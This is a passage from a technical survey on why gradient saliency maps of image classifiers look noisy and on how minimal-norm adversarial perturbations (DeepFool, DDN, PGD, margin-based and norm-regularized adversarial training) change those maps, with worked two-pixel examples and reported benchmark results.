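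The best classifier's gradient is $(1, -0.8)$ for every image, so a map of absolute values shows the second pixel, which contains no class signal, nearly as bright as the informative first pixel. As in the first version, this apparent noise accurately reflects the model. A removal test would confirm this, because fixing the second pixel at zero lowers accuracy from 95.2% to 84.1%. SmoothGrad does not change the map, because it averages identical gradients.

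The suppressor can even get a larger weight than the signal. Haufe and colleagues chose a covariance for which the best weights are proportional to $(1, 2)$, although the second channel's correlation with the class was only 0.04. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) explain why this happens in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They call the unwanted component of the data the distractor, and the best weights must be perpendicular to it, so they have to turn when it changes direction. In their two-dimensional example, the distractor alone therefore determines the direction of the gradient, and a change in the signal's direction affects only the gradient's size and sign.

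It is less clear how much of this carries over to deep networks. For each neuron in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, Kindermans and colleagues estimated the signal that the neuron detects, subtracted it from the neuron's input and measured how much information about the neuron's output remained. In the first layer, estimates based on the neuron's weights removed some of the information. In higher layers they did little better than random directions, while estimates learned from the data did much better in every layer. This suggests that distractors shape most of the network's weights. However, only the first layer's weights act directly on pixels, and those weights matched the signal best.

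A little blur is enough to create suppressors in images. *EXACT* (2024) describes test images of T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on smoothed random noise. Smoothing makes background pixels correlate with pixels inside the shape, so a classifier can use the background to subtract noise from the shape, and attribution methods tend to highlight that background. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also reports poor results for many popular methods on linear data. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated too, so suppressors are probably common in photographs, although nobody can directly identify which pixels they are.

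Haufe and colleagues correct a linear model's map without retraining by multiplying the weights $w$ by the covariance of the data, $\Sigma$. They call the result the activation pattern. In the two-pixel case, $\Sigma w$ is proportional to $(0.36, 0)$, so the suppressor's score is zero. The methods that Wilming and colleagues found to give the suppressor a score of exactly zero all used statistics of the data in this way. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image, uses only the model and did not give it a zero score.

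To isolate this cause, one can break the correlation and retrain the network. If the second pixel is shuffled among the images, its noise no longer matches the first pixel's, and the best weights become $(1, 0)$. With photographs, one can instead paste each object onto a background from another photograph. Static from suppressors in the background should then fade from the new network's maps.

### Weights that training never changed

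Some weights may mean nothing at all. Networks start with random weights, and gradient descent changes a first-layer weight only in response to the pixels it multiplies. If the layer computes $Wx + b$ and the error signal for training image $x_i$ is $\delta_i$, one training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i \delta_i x_i^T$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Now take a direction $u$ that is perpendicular to every training image, so that $x_i^T u = 0$. Then $\Delta W u = 0$ at every step, and $Wu$ keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. The input gradient contains this leftover, because the chain rule multiplies by $W$ on the way back to the pixels.

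For example, the corner pixels of the MNIST digits are black in every image. A fully connected network trained on these digits without any penalty on its weights would have random gradients in the corners. The map would correctly show that brightening a corner pixel changes the score, but it would reveal nothing about how the network classifies digits. The unchanging patch in Kim and colleagues' experiment is similar, except that its pixels were not zero, so their weights could act as an extra constant.

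The effect is probably weaker in convolutional networks. A first-layer filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and patches of natural images vary at least slightly in all 27 directions. But the weights change slowly in directions with little variation, and may stay close to their starting values there. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, also removes what remains of the starting values. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, an unused weight falls to 61% of its starting value after 10,000 steps and to 2% after 80,000.

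The simplest test is to retrain the same network from different random weights. Static left over from the initial weights changes with each run, whereas the best weights for cancelling correlated noise are the same whatever the starting point. Fluctuating gradients also differ between runs, so one should average each map over noisy copies of the input before comparing the maps. A second check is to start with smaller weights, which should weaken the leftover static in proportion.

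### Grids from pooling and strides

Most convolutional networks shrink the image in stages. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient flows back to that position and the others get zero. Average-pooling gives every position in the window an equal share of the gradient. Strided convolutions, whose filters move several pixels at a time, can also give neighbouring pixels unequal gradients. If a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two, every other pixel lies under two windows and the rest lie under one. With equal weights, the gradient along a row alternates between 1 and 2, whatever the image shows.

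*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the map's spatial frequencies, which describe how finely brightness varies across it. (The frequencies of Mehrpanah and colleagues describe how the score varies as a pixel's value changes, so a low-pass filter for one kind of frequency is not a low-pass filter for the other.) In a ResNet50, the share of fine detail in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so training cannot be the reason. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced the fine detail in the gradients. VGG-16 behaved similarly.

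Muzellec and colleagues changed the pooling and the noise changed with it, which is better evidence of a cause than most of the other explanations have. They did not show that pooling accounts for all of the noise, and a network without max-pooling can still have a noisy map.

They also used the gradient to predict how small changes to an image would affect the output. Removing the gradient's high frequencies hardly worsened the predictions, so they concluded that the fine detail is mostly an artefact. That conclusion depends on which changes are tested. A small enough perturbation built from the same fine detail would still change the score, and an attacker would exploit this.

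A grid tied to fixed pixel positions is easy to detect by averaging the absolute gradient maps of a thousand images. Objects appear in different places in different photographs, so they blur together in the average while the grid remains. Repeating this with an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the grid the architecture creates by itself. Max-pooling may not leave a fixed grid, because the position of the maximum varies with the image. To test for its effect, one can replace it with average-pooling, as Muzellec and colleagues did, and see whether the fine detail fades.

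### Real patterns that people cannot see

The noise may also accurately show features that the network relies on. Smilkov and colleagues allowed for this possibility before proposing their own explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for it. The paper argues that images contain faint patterns that predict the class well but that people do not notice, and that standard networks learn them because training rewards only accuracy.

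In their main experiment, they perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the dataset looked almost entirely mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that are useful for recognising real objects.

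Kim and colleagues, by contrast, used a patch to show that a gradient map can highlight pixels that contain no information. They added that not all noise is necessarily of this kind. The two findings are compatible, because a map can contain both real and meaningless patterns.

Suppressors are harder to tell apart from faint patterns, because the network uses the pixels in both cases and a removal test will detect this. They differ in whether the pixels are informative by themselves, which one can test by training a separate classifier on only the pixels where the map looks like static. If it beats chance on new images, those pixels carry class information. If it does no better than chance, yet removing those pixels from the full images lowers accuracy, they are suppressors, like the second pixel in the two-pixel classifier. In photographs, these pixels will often include both, and ordinary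 context, such as a lawn behind a dog, will also count as information.

### What averaging can remove

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of the noisy copies, which removes what differs between them and keeps what they share. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) makes the related point that averaging does not change the underlying attribution method and so inherits its sensitivities.

| Cause of the static | Effect of averaging over noisy copies | Other remedies |
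|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating gradient | Removes it if the noise is strong enough | A model with a steadier gradient |
| Irrelevant activations | Removes only what the noise switches on and off | Thresholding, or a model that filters them out |
| Cancelling correlated noise | None in a linear model | A different model, or a correction using the data's covariance |
| Weights that training never changed | None in a linear model | Retraining with weight decay or smaller starting weights |
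| Pooling and strides | Softens max-pooling, leaves fixed grids | A spatial filter, or a different architecture |
| Real but invisible patterns | Keeps them, or hides them if the noise is strong | A model that relies on other patterns |

Max-pooling is a mixed case because noise can change which pixel is largest. Suppose two pixels in a window have values 0.50 and 0.51. The plain gradient goes entirely to the second. If noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to each, the second is larger only about 53% of the time, so the averaged gradient is nearly equal for both.

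The last row of the table is the most concerning. If the static consists of real patterns, strong averaging can produce a map that looks cleaner but is less faithful to the original model, because it leaves out part of what the network uses.

Unlike SmoothGrad, adding noise during training changes the weights. Smilkov and colleagues found that training on noisy images also gave cleaner maps, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent ones. The two-pixel classifier illustrates one reason. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to both pixels during training doubles their variances but leaves the covariance at 0.8, so the best weights change from $(1, -0.8)$ to $(1, -0.4)$. This halves the suppressor's brightness, which averaging could not do, but it also lowers accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 91.7%. Random noise spreads its effect over all directions, while an adversarial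 perturbation concentrates on those to which the model is most sensitive.

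## Computing minimal-norm perturbations and training on them

A short formula gives the smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's prediction. Deep networks have no such formula, so the standard algorithms approximate the smallest perturbation by applying the linear formula repeatedly.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Let $f(x) = w^T x + b$, with the sign of $f$ giving the class. A perturbation $r$ reaches the boundary when $w^T r = -f(x)$. Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

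$$|f(x)| = |w^T r| \le \|r\| \, \|w\|_*$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm. No perturbation smaller than $|f(x)|/\|w\|_*$ can therefore reach the boundary, and these two reach it at exactly that size:

$$r_2 = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad r_\infty = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

The $\ell_2$ perturbation is parallel to $w$ and perpendicular to the boundary, while the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount.

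Take the two-pixel classifier with partly correlated noise, where $w = (1, -0.8)$, and the typical positive image $x = (1, 0)$, whose score is 1. The squared length of $w$ is 1.64 and the sum of its absolute values is 1.8, so

$$r_2 = -\tfrac{1}{1.64}(1, -0.8) \approx (-0.61, 0.49), \qquad r_\infty = -\tfrac{1}{1.8}(1, -1) \approx (-0.56, 0.56)$$

Their sizes are 0.78 and 0.56, each in its own norm. Adding either one to the image brings the score to zero.

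Plotted as an image, $r_2$ looks the same as the gradient map. The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation has the same magnitude at every pixel, so it is useless as an attribution map, although it may still be a good perturbation to train on.

### The nearest rival class

A network with many classes has a score $f_k$ for each one. Let $c$ be the predicted class. Class $k$ overtakes it when the difference $f_k - f_c$ rises to zero, so the linear formula applies to that difference, whose gradient is $\nabla f_k - \nabla f_c$. The nearest rival is the class with the smallest distance:

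$$\hat{l} = \arg\min_{k \neq c} \frac{|f_k - f_c|}{\|\nabla f_k - \nabla f_c\|_*}$$

The class with the nearest decision boundary need not be the one with the second-highest score. If a class scores 2 points below the top class and the gradient of their score difference has length 1, its boundary is 2 units away. If another class scores 3 points below the top class but the corresponding gradient has length 6, its boundary is only half a unit away.

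The $\ell_2$ perturbation points along $\nabla f_{\hat{l}} - \nabla f_c$, so it does not change pixels that raise both scores equally. This makes it class-discriminative with respect to only one rival class. If the nearest rival of "husky" is "wolf", the perturbation will concentrate on what separates huskies from wolves and may omit everything that separates both from cats.

### DeepFool, step by step

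DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear, moves to where the boundary would then be, and corrects itself:

1. Compute every class's score and gradient at the current image, starting with the original.
2. Treat the scores as linear and find the nearest rival with the formula above.
3. Move the image to that rival's linear boundary.
4. If the prediction has not changed, go back to step 1 with the moved image.
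5. Add up all the moves and enlarge the total by 2%.

The algorithm enlarges the total move because its steps can approach the boundary without crossing it. Suppose an image has a single pixel and the score is $f(x) = x^2 - 1$, with the boundary at $x = 1$. From $x = 3$, the algorithm moves to 1.67, then 1.13, then 1.01, and never reaches 1. Enlarging the total move by 2% takes the pixel to 0.97, on the other side. With two classes, these steps are Newton's method for finding the root of an equation.

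DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. On one CIFAR-10 network it took 1.1 seconds per image, while an older optimisation method took over 50 seconds and found slightly larger perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared it with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step. For GoogLeNet, that method's perturbations were about 25 times as large. But they measured size in $\ell_2$, which puts a method that moves all pixels equally at a disadvantage. When they used $\ell_\infty$ on smaller networks, the gap shrank to a factor of two or three.

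DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Each step starts from the latest image and nothing pulls the search back towards the original, so if the decision boundary is curved, the search can end at a boundary point that is not the nearest to the original image.

### Separating direction from length

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduces DDN, an algorithm that keeps looking for a shorter perturbation after the prediction has changed. DDN stores the perturbation's direction and length separately. Each iteration adjusts the direction with a step that raises the loss, then shrinks the length by 5% if the current image already fools the network and increases it by 5% if it does not. It then rescales the perturbation to that length and clips the pixels to their valid range.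 DDN returns the shortest perturbation that fooled the network.

A 5% reduction per iteration is large enough for a 100-iteration search to reach any length that matters. Starting from a length of 1, 100 reductions give about 0.006, close to the smallest change a 256-level image can represent.

Earlier attacks added the perturbation's length to the loss as a penalty and had to search for a suitable weight for it. On MNIST the best weight ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ depending on the image, so the search took most of the time. Carlini and Wagner's attack, the strongest of that kind, took over 35 hours on 1,000 ImageNet images, while DDN took about ten minutes and found shorter perturbations.

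DeepFool is still a good choice for a standard ImageNet network. It needed about 41 gradient computations per image and found perturbations with a median length of 0.27, compared with 0.32 for DDN with 100 iterations, but it failed on 1.5% of the images.

On robust networks, DeepFool can find perturbations that are much longer than necessary. For the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the average length was 4.96 with DeepFool and 1.84 with DDN. Tested with DeepFool alone, the network appears to have 93% accuracy against perturbations of length 1.5, but the best of three attacks reduced this to 67%. Perturbations computed with DeepFool during training may therefore stop being minimal as the network becomes robust.

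### The perturbation itself as an explanation

Some people want the cleaner map but cannot retrain the model. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2021) display the perturbation without changing the network. They start from counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome. For example, a bank might explain that it refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. An adversarial perturbation fits this definition exactly, so they ask why it does not highlight the object in the photograph.

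In a ReLU network, if the original and perturbed images lie in the same linear region, the linear formula applies, so the minimal $\ell_2$ perturbation is parallel to the gradient of the score difference and equally noisy. If the perturbation crosses into other regions, it also depends on their gradients, which makes it slightly steadier than the gradient at a single point.

Elliott and colleagues blame the rest on exploding gradients, meaning that a tiny change to the pixels can grow from layer to layer. They therefore look for an image $x'$ that changes the prediction without much disturbing the layers in between, by minimising

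$$\big(M(x') - T\big)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \|C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|x' - x\|_2^2$$

Here $M$ is the predicted class's score minus the highest score of any other class, $T$ is a negative target for $M$, and $C^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$. The middle term is a perceptual loss. The map shows the squared change at each pixel, averaged over the colour channels and usually blurred.

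The middle term helped on every benchmark. In the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of the map falls on the object, the success rate was 76.3% for the plain gradient, 81.2% for the perturbation without the term and 85.1% with it. The best competing method reached 88.0%. When Elliott and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region, the box missed the object in 46% of images without the term and 43% with it. They chose which layers to include using half of those same images, so the 43% is probably somewhat too low.

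One of their baselines ignores the network and marks the places where blurring changes the photograph most. In a test that restores the brightest pixels first and tracks the class score, this baseline scored 0.59, while the equally blurred perturbation scored 0.54 without the perceptual term and 0.62 with it. This makes the other scores harder to interpret, because a map can evidently do fairly well on such a test just by marking texture.

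The perceptual term steers the search away from the directions in which the network is most fragile, so the result is no longer the smallest perturbation. The map represents the object better, but it leaves out some of the sensitivity that an attacker could exploit.

### Training with a fixed budget

Fixed-budget training usually finds its perturbations by projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$, each step is

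$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget to its edge. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of $\epsilon/4$, which is enough to cross from one edge of the budget to the other. Every step needs a forward and a backward pass, so training takes roughly eleven times as long as usual.

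The norm and the budget stay fixed, and only the direction of the perturbation depends on the image. In the two-pixel case, a perturbation of size 0.3 stops well short of the boundary for an image with a score of 1 but goes far past it for one with a score of 0.2.

### Training at the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the alternative on a small scale, training existing networks for five more epochs on images perturbed by DeepFool. The average minimal perturbation grew by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for one of the CIFAR-10 networks. Test error fell slightly, for instance from 22.6% to 20.0% on the other CIFAR-10 network. They measured robustness with DeepFool, which overestimates the robustness of networks trained to resist attacks, so the sizes of the gains are doubtful. They also appear to have reused the same perturbed images for all five epochs instead of recomputing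 them as the network changed.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, give this kind of training a theoretical basis. They call the size of an image's minimal-norm perturbation its margin and try to make the margins larger. A margin is the result of a search, so it is not obvious how to differentiate it with respect to the weights. They prove that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point, with a suitable step size, increases the margin, so differentiating the margin is unnecessary.

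To see why, we can plot the best wrong class's lead over the right one along the line from the image to that point. The curve starts below zero and reaches zero at the boundary. If training lowers the curve at that crossing, the crossing has to move outwards.

One training step on the two-pixel classifier confirms this. The nearest boundary point to $(1, 0)$ is $(0.39, 0.49)$, which keeps the positive label. With the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-f})$ and a learning rate of 0.2, the step adds $(0.039, 0.049)$ to the weights, changing them from $(1, -0.8)$ to $(1.039, -0.751)$. The $\ell_2$ margin rises from 0.78 to 0.81, and the weight on the uninformative pixel shrinks slightly in magnitude.

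Training with a fixed budget instead lowers the curve at distance $\epsilon$. Ding and colleagues show that if $\epsilon$ is smaller than the margin, this training raises a lower bound on the margin. If $\epsilon$ is larger, it raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink. They tested this by measuring the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After training with a fixed $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after their method. That budget was the largest of the five they tried, so the comparison shows fixed-budget training close to its worst.

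Their training loop treats each batch as follows:

1. Separate the images that the network currently gets right from those it gets wrong. The wrong ones receive ordinary training, because they have no margin to enlarge.
2. For each correctly classified image, run PGD with the budget set to the margin found for that image in the previous epoch.
3. Search along the line through the original and perturbed images, halving the interval ten times, to find where the prediction changes.
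4. If the margin is below a ceiling $d_{\max}$, train on the boundary image with its correct label, at a weight of two thirds, and on the clean image at one third. If the margin is above the ceiling, use only the clean image.
5. Update the weights and store the new margins.

The halving needs only forward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the halving adds about a third to the running time of a ten-step PGD search.

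The margin method was much less sensitive to its main setting than fixed-budget training. For $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, raising its ceiling from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.4%, while raising a fixed budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it from 85.1% to 68.9%. When both were well tuned, they were about equally robust, with best accuracies against attacks of size 8/255 of 47.2% for the margin method and 46.5% for fixed-budget PGD. TRADES, another fixed-budget method, reached 52.9%. The advantage of training at the boundary is therefore that it avoids having to guess the right budget.

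Rony and colleagues trained on DDN perturbations, with the length capped at 1 for CIFAR-10. Images further than that from the decision boundary never reach it, so this is minimal-norm training only for images within that distance. The search is slow, at 100 iterations per image, and they used it only for the last 30 epochs, after 200 epochs on clean images. Against $\ell_2$ attacks of length 0.5, the network kept 67.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the published network of Mądry and colleagues. The two networks also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the perturbations may not explain the whole gap. Ding and colleagues found that their method and DDN training gave similar $\ell_2$ robustness.

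### Putting a price on the perturbation

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, start from the map they want and work back to the perturbation. Their training has no hard limit on size, but charges the attacker a price $h(\delta)$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\delta \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y) - h(\delta)\Big]$$

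Write $g$ for the input gradient of the loss. For small perturbations the loss is roughly $L(\theta, x, y) + \delta^T g$, so the attacker's best result is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + h^\star(g), \qquad h^\star(g) = \max_\delta \big(\delta^T g - h(\delta)\big)$$

The function $h^\star$ is the Fenchel conjugate of $h$, so penalising perturbations according to $h$ is nearly the same as penalising the gradient according to $h^\star$. If $h$ is zero up to an $\ell_\infty$ size of $\epsilon$ and infinite beyond it, the gradient penalty is $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. This special case is ordinary fixed-budget training, which penalises the dual norm of the gradient. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives the same penalty for two-layer ReLU networks in the limit of infinite width and a vanishing budget.

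For the two-pixel classifier, the approximation is close at a small budget and less accurate at a larger one. With the logistic loss, the image $(1, 0)$ has $g = (-0.27, 0.22)$ and $\|g\|_1 = 0.48$. A budget of 0.1 should raise the loss by 0.048 and actually raises it by 0.052. A budget of 0.5 should raise it by 0.24 but raises it by 0.33.

In deep networks the approximation can be much worse. Gong and colleagues bound the error by $\lambda\epsilon^2/2$, where $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient changes and $\epsilon$ is an $\ell_2$ length. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.01 has an $\ell_2$ length of 3.9 on a 224-by-224 colour image, so $\epsilon^2$ is about 15. A ReLU network also has no finite $\lambda$, because its gradient jumps. The argument is weakest for networks with shattered gradients, which most need adversarial training.

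They also make a slip in connecting the loss to the map. To get the loss gradient, they multiply the gradient of the correct class's probability by that probability, but for the cross-entropy loss they should divide by it. The two results agree when the network is nearly certain of the correct class, but differ by a factor of four at a probability of 0.5.

Gong and colleagues tried three penalties with an EfficientNet on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The $\ell_1$ penalty favours maps with few bright pixels. The group penalty sums the $\ell_2$ lengths of patches, which favours maps with few bright patches. The elastic net combines $\ell_1$ with a squared $\ell_2$ term and should give steadier maps. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is zero if all pixels are equally bright and approaches 100% as the brightness concentrates in a few pixels. For DiffROAR, they trained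 new networks on images without either the map's highest-ranked or its lowest-ranked pixels and took the difference in accuracy. A higher score means the map ranks pixels that matter for the task more highly.

| Penalty on the gradient | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 46.5% | 1.81% | 89.0% |
| $\ell_1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 56.7% | 2.95% | 90.5% |
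| $\ell_1$, $\epsilon = 0.10$ | 65.5% | 1.97% | 78.9% |
| Group, $\epsilon = 1.00$ | 52.7% | 0.40% | 83.8% |
| Elastic net, $\epsilon_1 = 0.01$, $\epsilon_2 = 0.05$ | 57.4% | 3.24% | 87.7% |

A small amount of either $\ell_1$ or elastic net improved both sparsity and DiffROAR with little or no loss of accuracy. Larger amounts gave sparser maps that highlighted useful pixels less accurately, and the strong group penalty did worse than no penalty, so sparsity is a poor guide to how much to use.

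They also claim that their maps lose no fidelity, unlike maps cleaned up afterwards. Deleting the weak pixels from a finished gradient map, for example, reduced its score in a removal test by up to 36%. But they measured that loss only for clean-up methods, not for their own maps. They base their claim on the map still being the plain gradient, which is true by definition. However, it is the gradient of a different network, so it does not show how the original one made its decisions.

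How a perturbation adapts to the image depends on the penalty on its size. With a quadratic penalty, the perturbation is proportional to the loss gradient, so an image that the network classifies with near certainty is barely perturbed. A minimal-norm search usually gives such images the largest perturbations, because they tend to lie furthest from the decision boundary.

| Training | Fixed in advance | Adapts to each image | Search per image |
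|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-budget PGD | Norm and budget | Direction | About 10 gradient steps |
| Margin method of Ding and colleagues | Norm and ceiling $d_{\max}$ | Direction and length | 10 gradient steps and 10 forward passes |
| DDN training | $\ell_2$ norm and cap | Direction, and length up to the cap | 100 gradient steps |
| Priced perturbation | Form and strength of the price | Direction, and length unless the price is a hard budget | 1 or 7 gradient steps |

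Gong and colleagues also tried adding the gradient penalty directly to the loss, without perturbations. The resulting maps had no clear structure, which they attributed to the difficulty of optimising such a loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez had reported more readable gradients from a direct penalty, so this approach may work with other settings.

### Steering the map towards human attention

The same duality allows a different penalty for each pixel. Gong and colleagues used bird photographs with records of where experts looked when identifying the species. They penalised the squared gradient most heavily where the experts had looked least. As they strengthened the penalty, the overlap between the brightest 5% of the map and the 5% that the experts viewed most rose from 33% to 51%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. An equal penalty on all pixels left the overlap between 32% and 34%.

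The experiments went beyond the theory by giving a negative weight to the pixels that experts viewed most, so training changed those pixels in the direction that lowers the loss. The duality does not cover this case, because a term that rewards a large gradient is not a convex penalty. The method also needs gaze records for the training images, which few datasets have.

High overlap with the experts is weak evidence that the network reasons as they do, since the network was trained directly for that overlap. One would still have to check whether the highlighted pixels drive the prediction.

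### Gradient maps after minimal-norm training

Almost no one has examined gradient maps after minimal-norm training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, Rony and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues all focused on robustness. Gong and colleagues produced maps from models trained with hard limits and with penalties on perturbation size, and Tsipras and colleagues produced theirs from models trained with fixed limits.

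A brief search for exceptions found one candidate, the brain-scan study by McClure and colleagues, which may not qualify. They describe their adversarial noise as example-specific and limit its $\ell_2$ norm to $\epsilon$. This could mean that the norm adapts to each scan, or only that each scan gets its own noise pattern. Munroe and colleagues, who seem to be describing the same network, call the noise the smallest that causes a misclassification, which would qualify. A wider search could find other studies.

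Rony and colleagues show the images that DDN produced when it attacked their DDN-trained networks. On MNIST, a few of the digits changed identity (a 0 came to look like a 6, for example), while the adversarial images for the standard network still looked like the original digits. Since a minimal $\ell_2$ perturbation roughly follows the gradient of the score difference, this indirectly suggests that the DDN-trained network's gradients contained some of the shape of the rival digit. On CIFAR-10, most of the perturbed images still looked like the original class.

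### Signs that training has gone wrong

Training on single-step perturbations can collapse, as it did for Andriushchenko and Flammarion. One step along the network's own gradient then no longer produces an image that fools it, although a longer search still would. Accuracy against the single-step attack therefore looks excellent. The gradient map probably turns noisy again, since gradient alignment collapses too. Running an attack of ten or more steps on a few hundred validation images after every epoch is enough to detect the collapse.

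This matters for Gong and colleagues' results because their one-step $\ell_1$ training is exactly the fast gradient sign method. They tested how well their maps withstood attacks but did not report the classifier's accuracy under a multi-step attack. But their maps looked clean, and seven-step training gave maps of similar visual quality, so a collapse seems unlikely.

A more general problem is masked gradients, which prevent the attack from finding nearby adversarial examples, as in the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. If this happens during training, the search fails and the training images are too easy. One sign of masking is that an attack that doesn't use the network's gradient succeeds where PGD fails. Ding and colleagues ran such an attack on 100 test images for each of their $\ell_\infty$ networks and found no case of this. They did see a milder form of the problem when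 they trained without the clean images. The loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary, which is why the clean images make up a third of their loss.

A failed search can go unnoticed in minimal-norm training. DDN training uses the clean image when the attack finds no adversarial example, so a network that the attack can no longer fool gets ordinary training from then on. It helps to record how often the search fails and to measure some margins with a second algorithm. If the two measurements differ as much as 4.96 and 1.84, as they did on the robust MNIST network, at least one is far from minimal.

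The budget can also be too large for the data. In the two-pixel problem, the average images of the two classes are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1, an attacker can shift every image one unit towards the middle, which makes the classes identical, so no classifier can do better than chance. Something similar seems to have happened when Ding and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 24/255. Accuracy on clean images was 10.9%, barely above chance for ten classes. Increasing the budget gradually over the first 50 epochs raised clean accuracy to 58.4%.

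In a ten-class problem, the warning sign is a training loss that stays near $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, the value for a network that gives every class the same probability. Such a network has almost no gradient, so its map is blank. Gong and colleagues saw this when they trained a network adversarially on random labels. It gave the same output for every image, and its gradient maps were zero everywhere.

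A budget that is only somewhat too large is harder to spot, because the maps may keep looking better while accuracy falls. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports this trade-off between test accuracy and gradient interpretability on CIFAR-10. Minimal-norm perturbations reduce the risk but do not remove it. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues doubled or tripled the length of DeepFool's perturbations, fine-tuning on them made the network less robust, and some of the enlarged perturbations turned one digit into another. For an image far from every decision boundary, even the smallest successful perturbation may be large enough to do that, so minimal-norm training still needs a ceiling such as $d_{\max}$.

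## How adversarial training changes the gradient

When the perturbation budget is small, adversarial training is close to ordinary training plus a penalty on the input gradient, even though its objective has no explicit term for the gradient map. That penalty and the norm it uses explain much of how the map changes.

### The worst-case loss to first order

To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by $\delta^T g$, where $g$ is the input gradient of the loss. As in the priced version of Gong and colleagues, a fixed budget then becomes a penalty on the dual norm of $g$:

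$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \epsilon \|g\|_*$$

An $\ell_\infty$ budget penalises the sum of the absolute derivatives, and an $\ell_2$ budget penalises the gradient's length. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, write the penalty for the cross-entropy loss as $\epsilon\|\nabla p_y\|_*/p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. For the same probability gradient, a lower $p_y$ gives a larger penalty.

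For a linear classifier no approximation is needed. If the loss is $\phi(-y\,w^T x)$ for some increasing function $\phi$, the worst case within an $\ell_\infty$ budget is

$$\phi\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w^T x\big)$$

as Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, show. The attacker takes the same amount, $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, off every image's score. This differs from an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights, because the term sits inside the loss and stops mattering for images that remain safely classified. With the logistic loss, an image whose score is still 5 after the attack pulls on the weights with a slope of 0.007, compared with 0.5 for an image at the boundary.

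In deep networks the penalty seems to account for only part of the effect. Helland and VanHoudnos trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an explicit first-order penalty and others on actual $\ell_\infty$ perturbations with a fixed budget of 8/255. The penalised network was more robust than a standard one but less robust than those trained on perturbations. Helland and VanHoudnos then started from random noise and followed each network's gradient towards a chosen class for 2,048 steps. The penalised network produced recognisable parts, such as tyres and antler-like shapes, while the networks trained on perturbations produced more complete objects. The images were judged only by eye, but they suggest that a direct penalty can give structured gradients, which Gong and colleagues failed to get that way.

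### The two-pixel classifier under attack

The two-pixel problem with partly correlated noise also has an exact solution under attack. With $\mu = (1, 0)$ and $\Sigma$ as before, a linear classifier with weights $w$ that faces a fixed budget is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^T\mu - \epsilon\|w\|_*}{\sqrt{w^T \Sigma w}}\right)$$

Adversarial training with the logistic loss leads to the same direction of $w$ as maximising this probability, because with Gaussian noise the best loss for a given direction depends only on the fraction in brackets. For an $\ell_2$ budget, setting the derivative of the fraction to zero gives

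$$w \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\mu$$

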